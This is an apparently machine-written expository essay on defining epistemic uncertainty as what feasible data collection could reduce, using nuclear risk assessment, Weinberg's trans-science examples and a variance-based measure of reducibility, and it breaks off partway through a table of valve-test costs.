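# Defining epistemic uncertainty as what feasible data collection could reduce

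## Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis

Risk analysis studies what can go wrong in a system such as a power station or a dam, how likely each failure is, and what harm it would cause. Analysts seldom know these things exactly, and they commonly sort their uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) is what they attribute to chance or natural variability in the process they are modelling. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek word for knowledge) is what they attribute to missing knowledge about the process, its parameters or the right model of it. Many authors add that more data can reduce only the epistemic kind.

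Limiting the definition to feasible data collection matters in practice because an engineer or regulator with a research budget wants to know which uncertainties the money could reduce. But the definition leaves open who must be able to collect the data, and how soon. Data cost money and take time, and some people may be unable to collect them at all. An analyst who has to report next month may not be able to reduce an uncertainty that a national laboratory could reduce in ten years.

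### Probabilistic risk assessment in outline

The two terms have official standing in nuclear safety. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) notes that they appear in many documents of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and in the industry's consensus standard. Both the documents and the standard concern probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the frequencies and probabilities of component failures, human errors and hazards to estimate the frequency of accidents.

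The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* outlines an analysis that starts with an initiating event, a disturbance to normal operation such as a broken cooling pipe or the loss of grid power. The analyst draws an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. For each system, a fault tree shows which failures of pumps, valves or operators would disable it. For each path that ends in damage to the reactor core, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures along the path. The sum of these products is the core damage frequency. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how it would affect people and land.

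Suppose, as a much simplified case, that a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year and its only backup is one diesel generator. In industry-wide American figures from 2015, such generators failed 214 times in 75,452 trials, or about 0.0028 times per trial. The plant would then be without power 0.05 × 0.0028 = 0.00014 times a year, or roughly once in 7,000 years. Real plants have more than one line of defence, so the real calculation has many more terms.

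In a 2016 collection of answers to common questions about PRA, the NRC defines "frequency" as the average number of occurrences per unit of time, usually a year. An event with a constant frequency of 0.05 a year occurs once every twenty years on average, but there is about a 37 percent chance that it will not occur in a given twenty-year period. For very rare events, the average interval is a theoretical concept, as the NRC concedes, because nobody will observe one plant for 10,000 years.

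### The relief valve

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* lists three reasons PRA results are uncertain: reality is more complex than any computer model, analysts have imperfect information, and chance plays a part. The first two are epistemic and the third is aleatory.

The NRC training lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* illustrates the difference with a safety relief valve, which opens to release steam when the pressure gets too high. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is an aleatory uncertainty, which the NRC labels "irreducible". The true value of the valve's failure rate is an epistemic uncertainty, labeled "reducible". The lecture also applies the distinction to operators responding to a fire. Chance variation in the time they take to start the response procedure is aleatory, while uncertainty about which model best describes their response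 is epistemic.

Some numbers help to show why a single valve carries both. Let the valve fail on each demand with the same probability *f*, whatever happened before. The chance that it operates exactly *n* times and then fails is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ × *f*

With *f* = 0.01, the valve operates 99 times on average before it fails, with a standard deviation about as large. About one valve in ten fails within its first ten demands, and about 13 percent survive more than 200. An engineer who knew *f* exactly would still face this spread when predicting how long a particular valve will last.

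The engineer does not know *f* and has to estimate it from records, which vary greatly in length. The 2015 industry figures contain only 3 failures of explosive valves (valves that a small charge opens) in 713 trials. This gives an estimate of 0.0042, with a standard error of about 58 percent of the estimate. For the diesel generators, which had 214 failures, the standard error is about 7 percent. More trials would narrow the valve estimate much as past trials have narrowed the generator estimate. However, as the NRC also teaches, pooling records from many plants raises confidence in the figure for the population of plants, but not necessarily in the figure for the plant under study.

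### Probability of frequency

Nuclear analysts separate aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in their calculations by using two distributions. The first gives the probability of events for a fixed value of a parameter such as *f*, and the second gives the analyst's degree of belief in each possible value of that parameter. This convention is usually called "probability of frequency".

The phrase comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which sought to end a long dispute over whether probability is the result of repeated trials or a state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick held that both schools were right, but about different things. They used "frequency" for the outcome of a repeated experiment, including a thought experiment, and "probability" for a numerical measure of someone's confidence. They connected the two with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered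 coupons. Assigning a statement a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

Their example is a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. The fraction of heads in 10,000 future tosses is not yet known, so one describes it with a curve that spreads belief over the possible fractions. The curve carries more information, because one can derive the single number from it but not the reverse.

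The NRC's lecture gives the same idea in formulas. If the coin's long-run fraction of heads is *f*, the chance of *n* heads in *m* tosses is the binomial

P(*n* | *f*) = [*m*! / (*n*! (*m* − *n*)!)] × *f*ⁿ × (1 − *f*)^(*m* − *n*)

This is the aleatory part. If the analyst is unsure of *f* and holds a distribution π(*f*) over its values, the overall chance is the average of the first formula, weighted by the second distribution:

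P(*n*) = ∫ P(*n* | *f*) π(*f*) d*f*, taken from 0 to 1

A comparison of two coins shows what the second distribution adds. The first is certainly fair. The second has *f* = 0.3 or *f* = 0.7, and the analyst thinks the two values equally likely. Both coins have a probability of heads of 0.5 on the next toss, so a bettor would have no reason to prefer either. If each coin is then tossed ten times and lands heads seven times, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5 for the fair coin. For the other coin, the analyst's probability that *f* = 0.7 rises from 50 to about 97 percent, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 0.69. The data have removed almost all the uncertainty about *f*, but the next toss is still very uncertain.

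For a real component, the second distribution is usually a smooth curve. In the lecture's example, an analyst thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be above or below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ and is 95 percent confident that it is below 7.8 × 10⁻⁵. Kaplan and Garrick used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to derive such a curve for the rate of turbine trips (automatic shutdowns of the turbine) at one plant. The analyst starts with a curve based on general engineering knowledge and the history of similar plants, then revises it using the number of trips at the plant over a given number of years.

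The curve is about the true trip rate, which Kaplan and Garrick define as the average over a thought experiment in which the plant runs for "millions, and millions of years". Further data are supposed to reveal this parameter, but it is by definition the result of a study that nobody could carry out, so actual data only bring the analyst closer to it.

Parameter uncertainty is only one form of epistemic uncertainty. Nuclear analysts still commonly use a three-part division from the 1980s, which Bensi and colleagues credit to Vesely and Rasmuson. Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs to a given model. Model uncertainty concerns the choice between competing models, or the gap between a model's predictions and reality. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out, including accidents that nobody has thought of. The NRC holds that completeness uncertainty cannot be quantified.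 Kaplan and Garrick were more hopeful, and proposed adding an "other" category to every list of scenarios and treating the years of operation without such an event as evidence about its frequency.

### Definition by source and definition by reducibility

Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty look easy to tell apart in the relief valve example, partly because two different tests give the same answer there. One test is where the uncertainty comes from, and the other is whether more data would reduce it.

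Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, classify uncertainty by its source. In their example, President Obama decided in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan, putting the odds that Osama bin Laden was inside at 55 to 45. Bin Laden either was or was not there, and Obama did not know which. The raid's success was uncertain in another way, because the same mission, run several times, would have worked on some occasions and failed on others. On this approach, reducibility is only a consequence of the source. If an uncertainty is due to missing knowledge, a search for information ought to reduce it.

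The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) also defines epistemic uncertainty by its source, as uncertainty "related to the lack of knowledge or confidence about the system or model". *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) instead classifies uncertainty by whether the modeller thinks it can be reduced, regardless of its source. It calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller "sees a possibility to reduce" it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility.

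Many authors treat lack of knowledge and reducibility as a single definition of epistemic uncertainty. Aguirre, Sallak and colleagues (2013), in *On the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, describe it as "attributed to the lack of knowledge, thus, it is reducible", provided that more information can be obtained. Only the word "thus" connects the two ideas. The American engineering societies behind the industry's PRA standard, whose wording the NRC reproduces in its glossary, likewise attribute epistemic uncertainty to incomplete knowledge and say that additional information can "in principle" reduce it. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, starts with reducibility instead, defining "reducible uncertainty" by what more data can do and then giving "lack of knowledge uncertainty" as another name for it.

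Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is reducible in the case of the relief valve, but not in every case. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn and keeps it hidden in a closed hand. The draw turns the colour from a matter of chance into a settled fact that an onlooker does not know. Classified by source, the uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic, although the odds are the same. People do respond to this change. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment in which Robinson and colleagues asked children aged four to six to catch a coloured block by placing trays under two doors. When the block had not yet been drawn, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it but not shown it, most put out a single tray and guessed. Classified by reducibility, however, the uncertainty is the same before and after the draw for an onlooker who may not look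 into the hand, because he has no way to learn the colour even once it is settled.

Measurement error raises the same difficulty in a laboratory. Kaizer (2020), in *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, reproduces an email from Edoardo Patelli, who welcomed a definition by reducibility for its simplicity. Patelli wrote that analysts should treat the error left by a sensor's limited precision as aleatory, since nobody can remove it. Classified by its source, the same error could equally be called epistemic, because the quantity has a definite value that the instrument fails to show. A better sensor might also make the error reducible, and therefore epistemic under Patelli's preferred definition.

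Whether an uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge is partly the analyst's choice. The NRC gives the example of a crack spreading through a weld, which depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal. If the question concerns a weld picked at random, those conditions vary by chance. If it concerns one particular weld, they are facts that an inspector could in principle find out. Some analysts regard all uncertainty as epistemic and treat the aleatory model as only a convenient way to include what they understand of the process. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, find that engineers still often mix the two kinds in their calculations. The mixture is hard to avoid when modeling wind load on a building. The wind itself is aleatory, but as Li and colleagues observe, engineers model it from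 past records, so their description of its randomness is also uncertain for lack of data.

Defining epistemic uncertainty by reducibility is directly useful to someone who must decide whether to collect more data. The definition is used often, but its wording varies. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. The words "in principle" in the PRA standard seem to set cost and access aside, whereas Aguirre and colleagues make reducibility depend on "our" being able to gather the information. For the explosive valve, which already has 713 trials, a manufacturer with a test rig and two years to spare could add many more, while a plant analyst with no rig and a decision due in a month could add none. A definition based on reducibility therefore has to specify who could reduce the uncertainty, at what cost and by when.

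## What "reducible" can mean, and studies nobody can afford

Risk analysts use the phrase "more data can reduce it" in at least three senses. An uncertainty is reducible in principle if some possible observation would reduce it, no matter what the observation would cost or who could make it. It is reducible as the modeller foresees it if they can see a way to reduce it. It is reducible by a feasible study if collecting data could reduce it within a stated budget, using only data the analyst can access, and by a stated deadline after which the data would be too late to affect the decision.

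The three readings of "reducible" give the same answer for a relief valve's failure rate when the analyst has a test rig, money and time, but they differ if one of these is missing.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller foresees a way to reduce it. They consider this definition practical because it shows which uncertainties in a model could be reduced. In lecture slides, Chabridon (2020) presents their view as treating the label as the analyst's decision rather than a fact of nature, and as useful mainly for "near-term" reduction of uncertainty and for openness with decision-makers.

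Their wording leaves two questions open. The first is what kind of possibility the modeller has to see, since a modeller may be able to describe a study in detail but not afford to run it. The second is what happens when the modeller is wrong about whether the uncertainty can be reduced. Two modellers with the same records and budget could classify the same uncertainty differently because only one of them had thought of a useful test, even though whether a feasible study exists doesn't depend on anyone having thought of it.

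### Covered coins, future events and false alarms

A tossed coin that has landed under someone's hand is a settled fact, like the hidden ball from the urn. An onlooker's uncertainty about it is reducible in principle, because looking under the hand would remove it entirely. A modeller who knows this also foresees the possibility of reducing it. But looking is a feasible study only if the onlooker may lift the hand before betting.

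Two people can also know different amounts about the same settled fact. In an example from the University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty*, a host spins a roulette wheel while two players have their backs turned. The host sees that the result is 10 and tells only one player that it is even. On a wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of them counted as even, that player's probability for 10 rises from 1/37 to 1/18, while the other's stays at 1/37. The players' access to data can also differ before either has learned anything, if the rules let only one of them turn round.

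Future events, such as a coin toss, are a problem for the in-principle reading. Anyone who waits will see how the coin lands. If that observation counts as reducing the uncertainty, then all uncertainty about the future is reducible and none of it is aleatory. The in-principle reading therefore needs a time limit, and the obvious one is to count only observations made before the event.

On the feasible-study reading, waiting counts as a way of collecting data only if the data arrive before the decision deadline, which may fall much earlier than the event. Suppose a festival organiser asks in January about the weather in July. Her lead time, meaning how far ahead the predicted period lies, is six months. If she has to book a site in March, her deadline is two months away. Measurements made in June would improve the forecast for July but come too late for her booking.

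Uncertainty about false alarms concerns both whether one will occur and how often they occur. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) considers a detector that might wrongly signal an attack. Even someone with a good estimate of the false-alarm rate cannot tell whether a false alarm will occur on a given day. The report says that nobody can reduce this uncertainty "on the spot", but that more testing of the detector can address it later.

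A numerical example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose analysts think it equally likely that the detector gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days or on 5 percent. The chance of a false alarm tomorrow is then 3 percent, and the variance of the outcome (counted as 1 for an alarm and 0 for none) is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Long testing could reveal the rate, which would lower the variance to 0.0099 if the rate is 1 percent and raise it to 0.0475 if the rate is 5 percent. These average 0.0287, so the analysts can expect the tests to remove only about 1.4 percent of the variance of tomorrow's outcome.

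The example also supports the National Academies' warning that better information may increase uncertainty, particularly by revealing sources of uncertainty that nobody had recognised. A definition based on reducibility therefore has to refer to the reduction an analyst expects before the study, averaged over its possible results.

Once an alarm has sounded, whether it is false is already settled, like the covered coin, and a second detector of a different type may help operators find out within minutes. Suppose operators put the chance that the attack is real at 10 percent, and the second detector picks up 95 percent of real attacks and wrongly signals in 3 percent of other cases. If it does not signal, the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.6 percent. This calculation holds only if the two detectors err independently. The National Academies caution that seemingly independent messages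 may share an error when analysts do not fully understand the sources of uncertainty.

### Learning and control

A manufacturer can also reduce uncertainty by control, which means making a better product. Suppose the opening pressures in a batch of relief valves have a standard deviation of 5 units. Tighter machining might bring this down to 2 units in the next batch. A plant that buys from the new batch will be less uncertain about when its valve opens, although nobody has learned anything about the old valves. The manufacturer could instead reduce uncertainty by learning, if it tested each old valve and wrote the opening pressure on a tag. The old valves would vary as much as before, but each buyer would know what to expect.

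The distinction came up in the correspondence that Kaizer reproduces, in which participants argued over whether a better sensor reduces aleatory uncertainty. Kaizer thought that in a broad sense it did, but only because the engineer had replaced one sensor with another. The scatter of the original sensor's readings had not changed, and more data could only improve the estimate of it. Scott Ferson, another risk analyst in the exchange, replied that this scatter was not aleatory at all. It obscures the true value of whatever the sensor is measuring, and an engineer can reduce it by averaging repeated readings. For example, if single readings scatter by 2 degrees, the average of 16 independent readings scatters by only 0.5 degrees. Averaging does not remove a constant bias in the sensor.

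Ferson reserved "aleatory" for variation in the population that the sensor measures. But he conceded that the labels become "relative rather than absolute" on close inspection, because the scatter across many readings of one fixed temperature is also a form of variability. Much of the dispute goes away once the parties name the quantity they are uncertain about. Averaging the readings helps determine the temperature, but only a different sensor would make the next reading easier to predict.

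A definition of epistemic uncertainty has to exclude control, meaning changes to the system that reduce its variability. Otherwise, any variability that an engineer could design away would count as missing knowledge, including the variability in dice rolls, which loading the dice reduces. The feasible-study reading excludes control by referring only to data collection. Control is still useful, and when aleatory uncertainty makes a decision hard, the National Academies name switching to a more reliable or independent detection technology as the main way to lessen that uncertainty's effects.

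### Weinberg's mice and reactors

Some uncertainties are plainly due to missing knowledge, but the study that would settle them is too large for anyone to carry out. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His main example is the genetic effect of low doses of radiation.

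In experiments at high doses, about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about 1/200 as much, would raise the rate by half a percent. That dose mattered for policy because radiation standards bodies had accepted roughly that much per year for part of the population. Weinberg reported that a direct experiment to detect the increase would take about 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence and 195 million at 60 percent.

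A standard calculation shows where such numbers come from. Let half of *N* mice receive the dose and the other half not. If a fraction *p* of unexposed mice carry a new mutation and the dose raises this by a proportion *d*, the exposed half will have about *dpN*/2 extra mutations. By chance alone, the difference between the halves will vary with a standard deviation of about √(*pN*). For the excess to be *z* standard deviations above zero, the experiment needs

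*N* = 4*z*² / (*d*²*p*)

With *d* = 0.005 and *z* = 1.645, the usual value for 95 percent confidence in a one-sided test, the figure of 8 billion mice implies a rate of one new mutation in about 18,500 unexposed animals. For 60 percent confidence, *z* is 0.253 and the formula gives about 190 million mice, close to Weinberg's figure.

Because *d* is squared, the number of mice needed falls with the square of the dose. In a footnote, Weinberg considers a dose 30 times higher, about what a woman might accumulate over her child-bearing years. The formula then gives 900 times fewer mice, or about 9 million, though Weinberg's figure is about 10 million. He adds that it would be hard to draw conclusions about people from the result.

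Uncertainty about the effect is epistemic on the in-principle reading, because only expense prevents the experiment. Weinberg also foresaw the experiment in enough detail to work out how many animals it would need. But no laboratory could run it, so the direct experiment gives no reason to call the uncertainty epistemic on the feasible-study reading. If every uncertainty must be either epistemic or aleatory, and no other study would help, this one must be aleatory. That is an odd label, because the effect of the dose on the mutation rate is a fixed but unknown quantity.

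But settling a question is harder than reducing uncertainty about it. Weinberg notes that experiments comparing X-rays with more highly ionising radiation gave indirect evidence about low doses. They suggested that the effect of X-rays grows with the square of the dose. If so, and if the doubling dose is still 30 roentgens, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025 percent, and the direct experiment would need 40,000 times as many mice. He calls this evidence suggestive rather than definitive, but it could still change a careful person's beliefs, and laboratories could afford the experiments that produced it. So some of the uncertainty could feasibly be reduced, even though the question stayed open.

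Weinberg's other main example is the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers combined component failure rates to get estimates such as one in 10 million per reactor per year. He doubted these estimates because they were so small and because nobody could prove that the analysis included every way a reactor could fail. He suggested that checking one directly would require building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even then, if the estimate were correct, there would be one accident on average and about a 37 percent chance of none.

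He describes trans-scientific questions as those that research cannot answer "reasonably rapidly and without disproportionate expense". This is close to the feasible-study reading, including a budget and a time limit, although he was describing a limit of science rather than defining epistemic uncertainty. He also applies the term to the behaviour of individuals, which he thinks is too variable to predict reliably, and to priorities within science, which depend on values. Expense is the obstacle only in the mice and reactor examples.

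A letter to the journal *Minerva*, printed under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutions of science are inherently unable to answer with questions that are unanswerable for now because of the limits of current knowledge. The mouse question fits neither description exactly, since the method was known and only the scale was impossible. Under the formula, a technique that revealed a thousand times as many mutations per mouse would cut the 8 billion animals to 8 million. An invention may therefore make a study affordable without any increase in the budget.

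By the 1980s, time had done some of this work for reactors. In *Science and Its Limits*, his chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986), Weinberg reasoned from the record since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, where the core of a light-water reactor (the commonest type, cooled by ordinary water) partly melted. The world's light-water reactors had since run for about 1,500 reactor-years without another core melt. If each reactor had a constant chance *r* of a core melt per year, the probability of such a record would be about

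e^(−1,500*r*)

For *r* = 1 in 1,000 this is 22 percent, so Weinberg concluded with 78 percent confidence that the true rate was lower. He expected that if 500 reactors ran without a core melt until 2000, he could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher than 1 in 3,000.

The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand, so the 78 percent is not that probability. The 78 percent also depends on where the count starts. Weinberg began counting just after the one accident on record, Three Mile Island, which had come after about 700 reactor-years. If the count includes those years and that accident, the chance of seeing no more than one core melt at a rate of 1 in 1,000 is about 35 percent, and the confidence drops from 78 to 65 percent. One could defend leaving the accident out, since Weinberg says that Three Mile Island differed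 from the reactors in the official risk study, but the decision affects the result as much as hundreds of reactor-years would.

Waiting also works only for fairly high rates. The official study had put the core-melt rate at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, 500 reactors would have to run for about 120 years without a core melt. For a rate of 1 in 10 million, they would have to run for about 60,000 years. A regulator deciding on a licence in 1986 could use the record of the first 1,500 reactor-years, but not the record up to 2000. Collecting such data also carries a risk, because it means running the reactors whose safety is in doubt.

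Weinberg suggested that the boundary of science may move towards rarer events as science progresses. In 1972 he had also described a way to avoid the mouse question. American rules allowed people near a nuclear plant to receive an average of up to 170 millirems of radiation a year, and engineers had learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of that or less. Controlling emissions this way left the effect of 170 millirems as uncertain as before, but fewer people needed to know it.

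### A change of class without a change in knowledge

These cases lead to an objection to defining epistemic uncertainty by feasible data collection. It has four premises:

1. An uncertainty is epistemic if, and only if, a feasible study would reduce it.
2. Any other uncertainty is aleatory.
3. Whether a study is feasible depends on the budget, the deadline and the analyst's access to data.
4. All three can change while the process under study, and everyone's knowledge of it, stay the same.

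The same uncertainty can therefore change from epistemic to aleatory even though nobody has learned anything and the process has not changed. The explosive valve has a record of 3 failures in 713 trials. If an agency funds another 2,000 trials, uncertainty about the failure probability is epistemic. If the agency withdraws the money before any of them are run, and nothing else would supply data, the uncertainty becomes aleatory.

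Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's wording allows similar changes. According to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post published by the machine learning conference ICLR, they argue that an uncertainty may be epistemic until the investigator decides to stop gathering information, and aleatory from then on. It becomes epistemic again if a new line of enquiry opens. In the post's example, a chatbot that does not know what a user means has reducible uncertainty as long as it can ask another question.

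Premises 3 and 4 are hard to deny, so anyone replying to the argument has to reject premise 1 or premise 2, or accept the conclusion and argue that it is harmless.

#### Keeping "in principle"

A defender of the words "in principle" in the PRA standard would reject premise 1. The uncertainty would then stay epistemic even if the money for the valve trials were withdrawn, because the trials would still be possible. But on this reading, little uncertainty would be aleatory. Weinberg observes that physicists who know a body's initial position and velocity, and the forces on it, can predict its path. On that view, an observer with good enough instruments could predict the result of a coin toss as the coin left the thumb.

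Earthquakes raise the same problem. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity* (2017), on earthquakes caused by injecting fluid into rock, accepts that their prediction would be deterministic given the exact physical model and parameters. It still treats part of the uncertainty as aleatory, and says that deciding which part is "the modeller's duty". The American committee that wrote the standard procedure for estimating earthquake hazard insisted on treating aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separately. Yet *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of the committee's report, quotes the committee as conceding that conceptually there is only one kind, lack of knowledge.

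Not all uncertainty becomes epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that a richer model can often make apparent noise predictable, but finds clear limits to this in fundamental physics. But few engineers would be satisfied with a definition that made valve failures and floods epistemic and only some events in physics aleatory.

A defender can avoid this result by holding the model fixed. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) calls aleatory uncertainty the variability that remains "even under perfect knowledge". For the relief valve, this has to mean perfect knowledge of its failure probability, not of every flaw in its metal. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic then depends on the model instead of the budget. ICLR Blogposts give the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. No amount of data will remove the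 resulting error while the analyst uses a straight line, so some researchers call it aleatoric (a variant of "aleatory"). Others call it epistemic, because the analyst could choose a better model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the analyst chooses the boundary between the two.

A definition that depends on the model is less of a problem than one that depends on the budget, because an analyst can state the model in the report, and the model doesn't change when a funder withdraws money. But knowing that a study is possible in principle does little to help someone decide whether to pay for it.

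#### Accepting the change of class

Another reply is that the conclusion is true but not a problem. A house can become unaffordable to a family without any change to the house, and nobody finds this paradoxical. If "epistemic" is short for "reducible by this analyst, with this budget, by this date", then whether an uncertainty is epistemic should change when the analyst, budget or date does. This fits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's practical aim. A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) report on nuclear safety margins notes a similar attitude among some analysts, who think that ambiguity between the two classes is unimportant if it does not affect what a study contributes to a decision.

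Sometimes it does affect the decision, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen themselves warn. Epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent on one another, and an analyst who misclassifies it may miss the dependence. Suppose a safety system fails only if two explosive valves both fail, and both have the same unknown failure probability. Squaring the estimate of 0.0042 gives a system failure probability of about 18 in a million. But if the true value is higher than the estimate, it is higher for both valves. Taking the standard error of 58 percent as the spread of the analyst's belief raises the system failure probability by a third, to about 24 in a million. This dependence remains after the research money is withdrawn, so an analyst who then relabelled the uncertainty as aleatory, and treated the two failures as independent for that reason, would understate the risk.

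The reply is also a problematic guide to spending. A regulator might set next year's research budget by looking at which uncertainties are epistemic. If an uncertainty is epistemic only when the present budget covers a study of it, then an unfunded uncertainty will look like one that funding could not reduce. The regulator needs to know what a study would achieve if it were funded. An analyst who would rather not do a study also gains an excuse. Both problems are less serious if analysts always state the budget, deadline and access that the label assumes, but a summary table that lists only the word "aleatory" omits them.

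#### Using two labels

A third option is to label the source of uncertainty and its reducibility separately. One label records whether the analyst attributes the uncertainty to chance or to missing knowledge, and the other records whether a feasible study would reduce it. If a study that would reduce missing knowledge becomes feasible, only the second label changes.

| Uncertain quantity | Attributed to | Would a feasible study reduce it? |
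|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the explosive valve, for a maker with a test rig and two years | Missing knowledge | Yes |
| The same probability, for a plant analyst with no rig and one month | Missing knowledge | No |
| Effect of 150 millirems on mutations in mice | Missing knowledge | Not by direct experiment |
| Next toss of a coin known to be fair, for a bettor who must decide beforehand | Chance | No |

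Ferson recommends something close to this. He thinks the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" are useful mostly in simple situations, and that whether and how someone can reduce an uncertainty is a separate question that matters more in practice. ICLR Blogposts similarly suggest that researchers look at what causes an uncertainty. They cite Baan and colleagues' list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, which contain both reducible and irreducible factors.

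Labeling source and reducibility separately would have prevented the mistake with the paired valves, because their dependence comes from the shared unknown probability, whether or not anyone can afford to estimate it better. The source label would still not be objective, since the analyst's choice of question determines whether some variation, such as the copper content of a weld, counts as chance or as an unknown fact. The reducibility label is too coarse. A "yes" could mean that a study would remove nearly all the uncertainty or hardly any of it, and neither "yes" nor "no" fits the mouse experiment well.

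#### Replacing the classes with a degree

Another approach drops the division into two classes and asks how much uncertainty a given study is expected to remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) develops this idea from decision theory. It measures uncertainty as the loss someone should expect from a decision when they choose the best action given their beliefs. A study can then be assessed by how much its data are expected to change that loss. Variance is a special case, where the degree of reducibility is the fraction of the current variance that the study is expected to remove.

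The mouse experiment shows the advantage of measuring reducibility by degree. Suppose a scientist thinks it equally likely that 150 millirems has no effect on the mutation rate or raises it by half a percent. A trial with one million mice would measure the increase with a standard error of about 27 percentage points, so on average it would remove less than a ten-thousandth of the variance. Under a strict reading of premise 1, that tiny reduction makes the uncertainty epistemic, and cancelling the trial makes it aleatory. If we measure the share of the variance that the trial could remove, cancelling it only changes that share from almost zero to zero.

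The degree still depends on budget, deadline and access, so it does not remove the relativity that prompted the objection. It also depends on a prior judgement about which results the study is likely to produce. A low figure can have different causes. If a coin is known to be fair, watching any number of practice tosses would remove none of the uncertainty about the next one. For the mice, the figure would also be close to zero with one million animals, but it would be around 40 percent with 8 billion.

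## Measuring how much uncertainty a feasible study would remove

An analyst can use the law of total variance to predict what fraction of the present variance a study would remove before anyone collects the data. Let *Y* be the uncertain quantity, such as the number of times a valve will fail next year, and let *D* be the data from a proposed study. The analyst doesn't know *D* yet, but can work out what to believe about *Y* after each possible result.

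Write E[*Y* | *D*] for the best estimate of *Y* after the study and Var(*Y* | *D*) for the variance that would remain. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so for any particular result

E[*Y*² | *D*] = Var(*Y* | *D*) + (E[*Y* | *D*])²

Averaging over all possible results turns the left side into E[*Y*²]. The average of the later estimates is the present estimate, E[*Y*], so subtracting (E[*Y*])² from both sides gives

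Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *D*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *D*])

This is the law of total variance. The first term on the right is the variance the analyst expects to be left with, so the expected reduction is

Var(E[*Y* | *D*]) = Var(*Y*) − E[Var(*Y* | *D*)]

The left side is the variance of the analyst's future estimate. A study therefore removes a lot of variance, on average, exactly when its results could move the estimate a long way. The expected reduction is never negative, and it is zero if no possible result would change the estimate.

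### The feasibly reducible share

The feasibly reducible share of the uncertainty about *Y* is the largest expected reduction that any feasible study offers, divided by the present variance. With *B* for the budget, *T* for the deadline and *A* for the set of data sources the analyst may reach, it is

*R*(*B*, *T*, *A*) = max Var(E[*Y* | *D*]) / Var(*Y*)

The share is at least 0, because doing nothing is always feasible, and it cannot exceed 1. Several small studies count as one study if together they fit within the limits.

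The share cannot fall when a limit is relaxed. A bigger budget, a later deadline or a new source of data leaves every feasible study feasible and may add others, and the share is set by whichever feasible study would remove the most uncertainty. The share may stay the same, for example if the analyst gets more money but only the deadline was limiting the choice of study. This assumes that *Y* and the analyst's present beliefs don't change, and that the new deadline still falls before the event, because otherwise the analyst could simply wait and observe the outcome.

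### A valve with an unknown failure probability

Suppose a valve fails on each demand with an unknown probability *p*, and the analyst's beliefs about *p* follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution. This represents roughly as much information as a record of 1 failure in 100 trials. The distribution has a mean of 0.01 and gives about a 5 percent chance that *p* is above 0.03.

Let *Y* be the number of failures in the next 100 demands. For an analyst who knew *p*, the variance of *Y* would be 100*p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.98 over the Beta distribution. Not knowing *p* adds 100² × Var(*p*), which is also 0.98. The total is about 1.96, so even a study that revealed *p* exactly would remove only half of this variance.

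Tests on the valve reveal *p* gradually. After *n* tests with *x* failures, the analyst's beliefs become Beta(1 + *x*, 99 + *n* − *x*), and the new estimate of *p* is (1 + *x*) / (100 + *n*). Across the possible values of *x*, the variance of this estimate is *n* / (*n* + 100) of the present variance of *p*. The share of the variance of *Y* that *n* tests remove is therefore

0.5 × *n* / (*n* + 100)

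The third column of this table shows how much uncertainty the tests would remove if each cost $1,000. The other columns show how much the same tests would remove for a single demand and for the next 900.

| Tests | Cost | Share, next 100 demands | Share, next demand | Share, next 900 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $25,000 | 10% | 0.2% | 18% |
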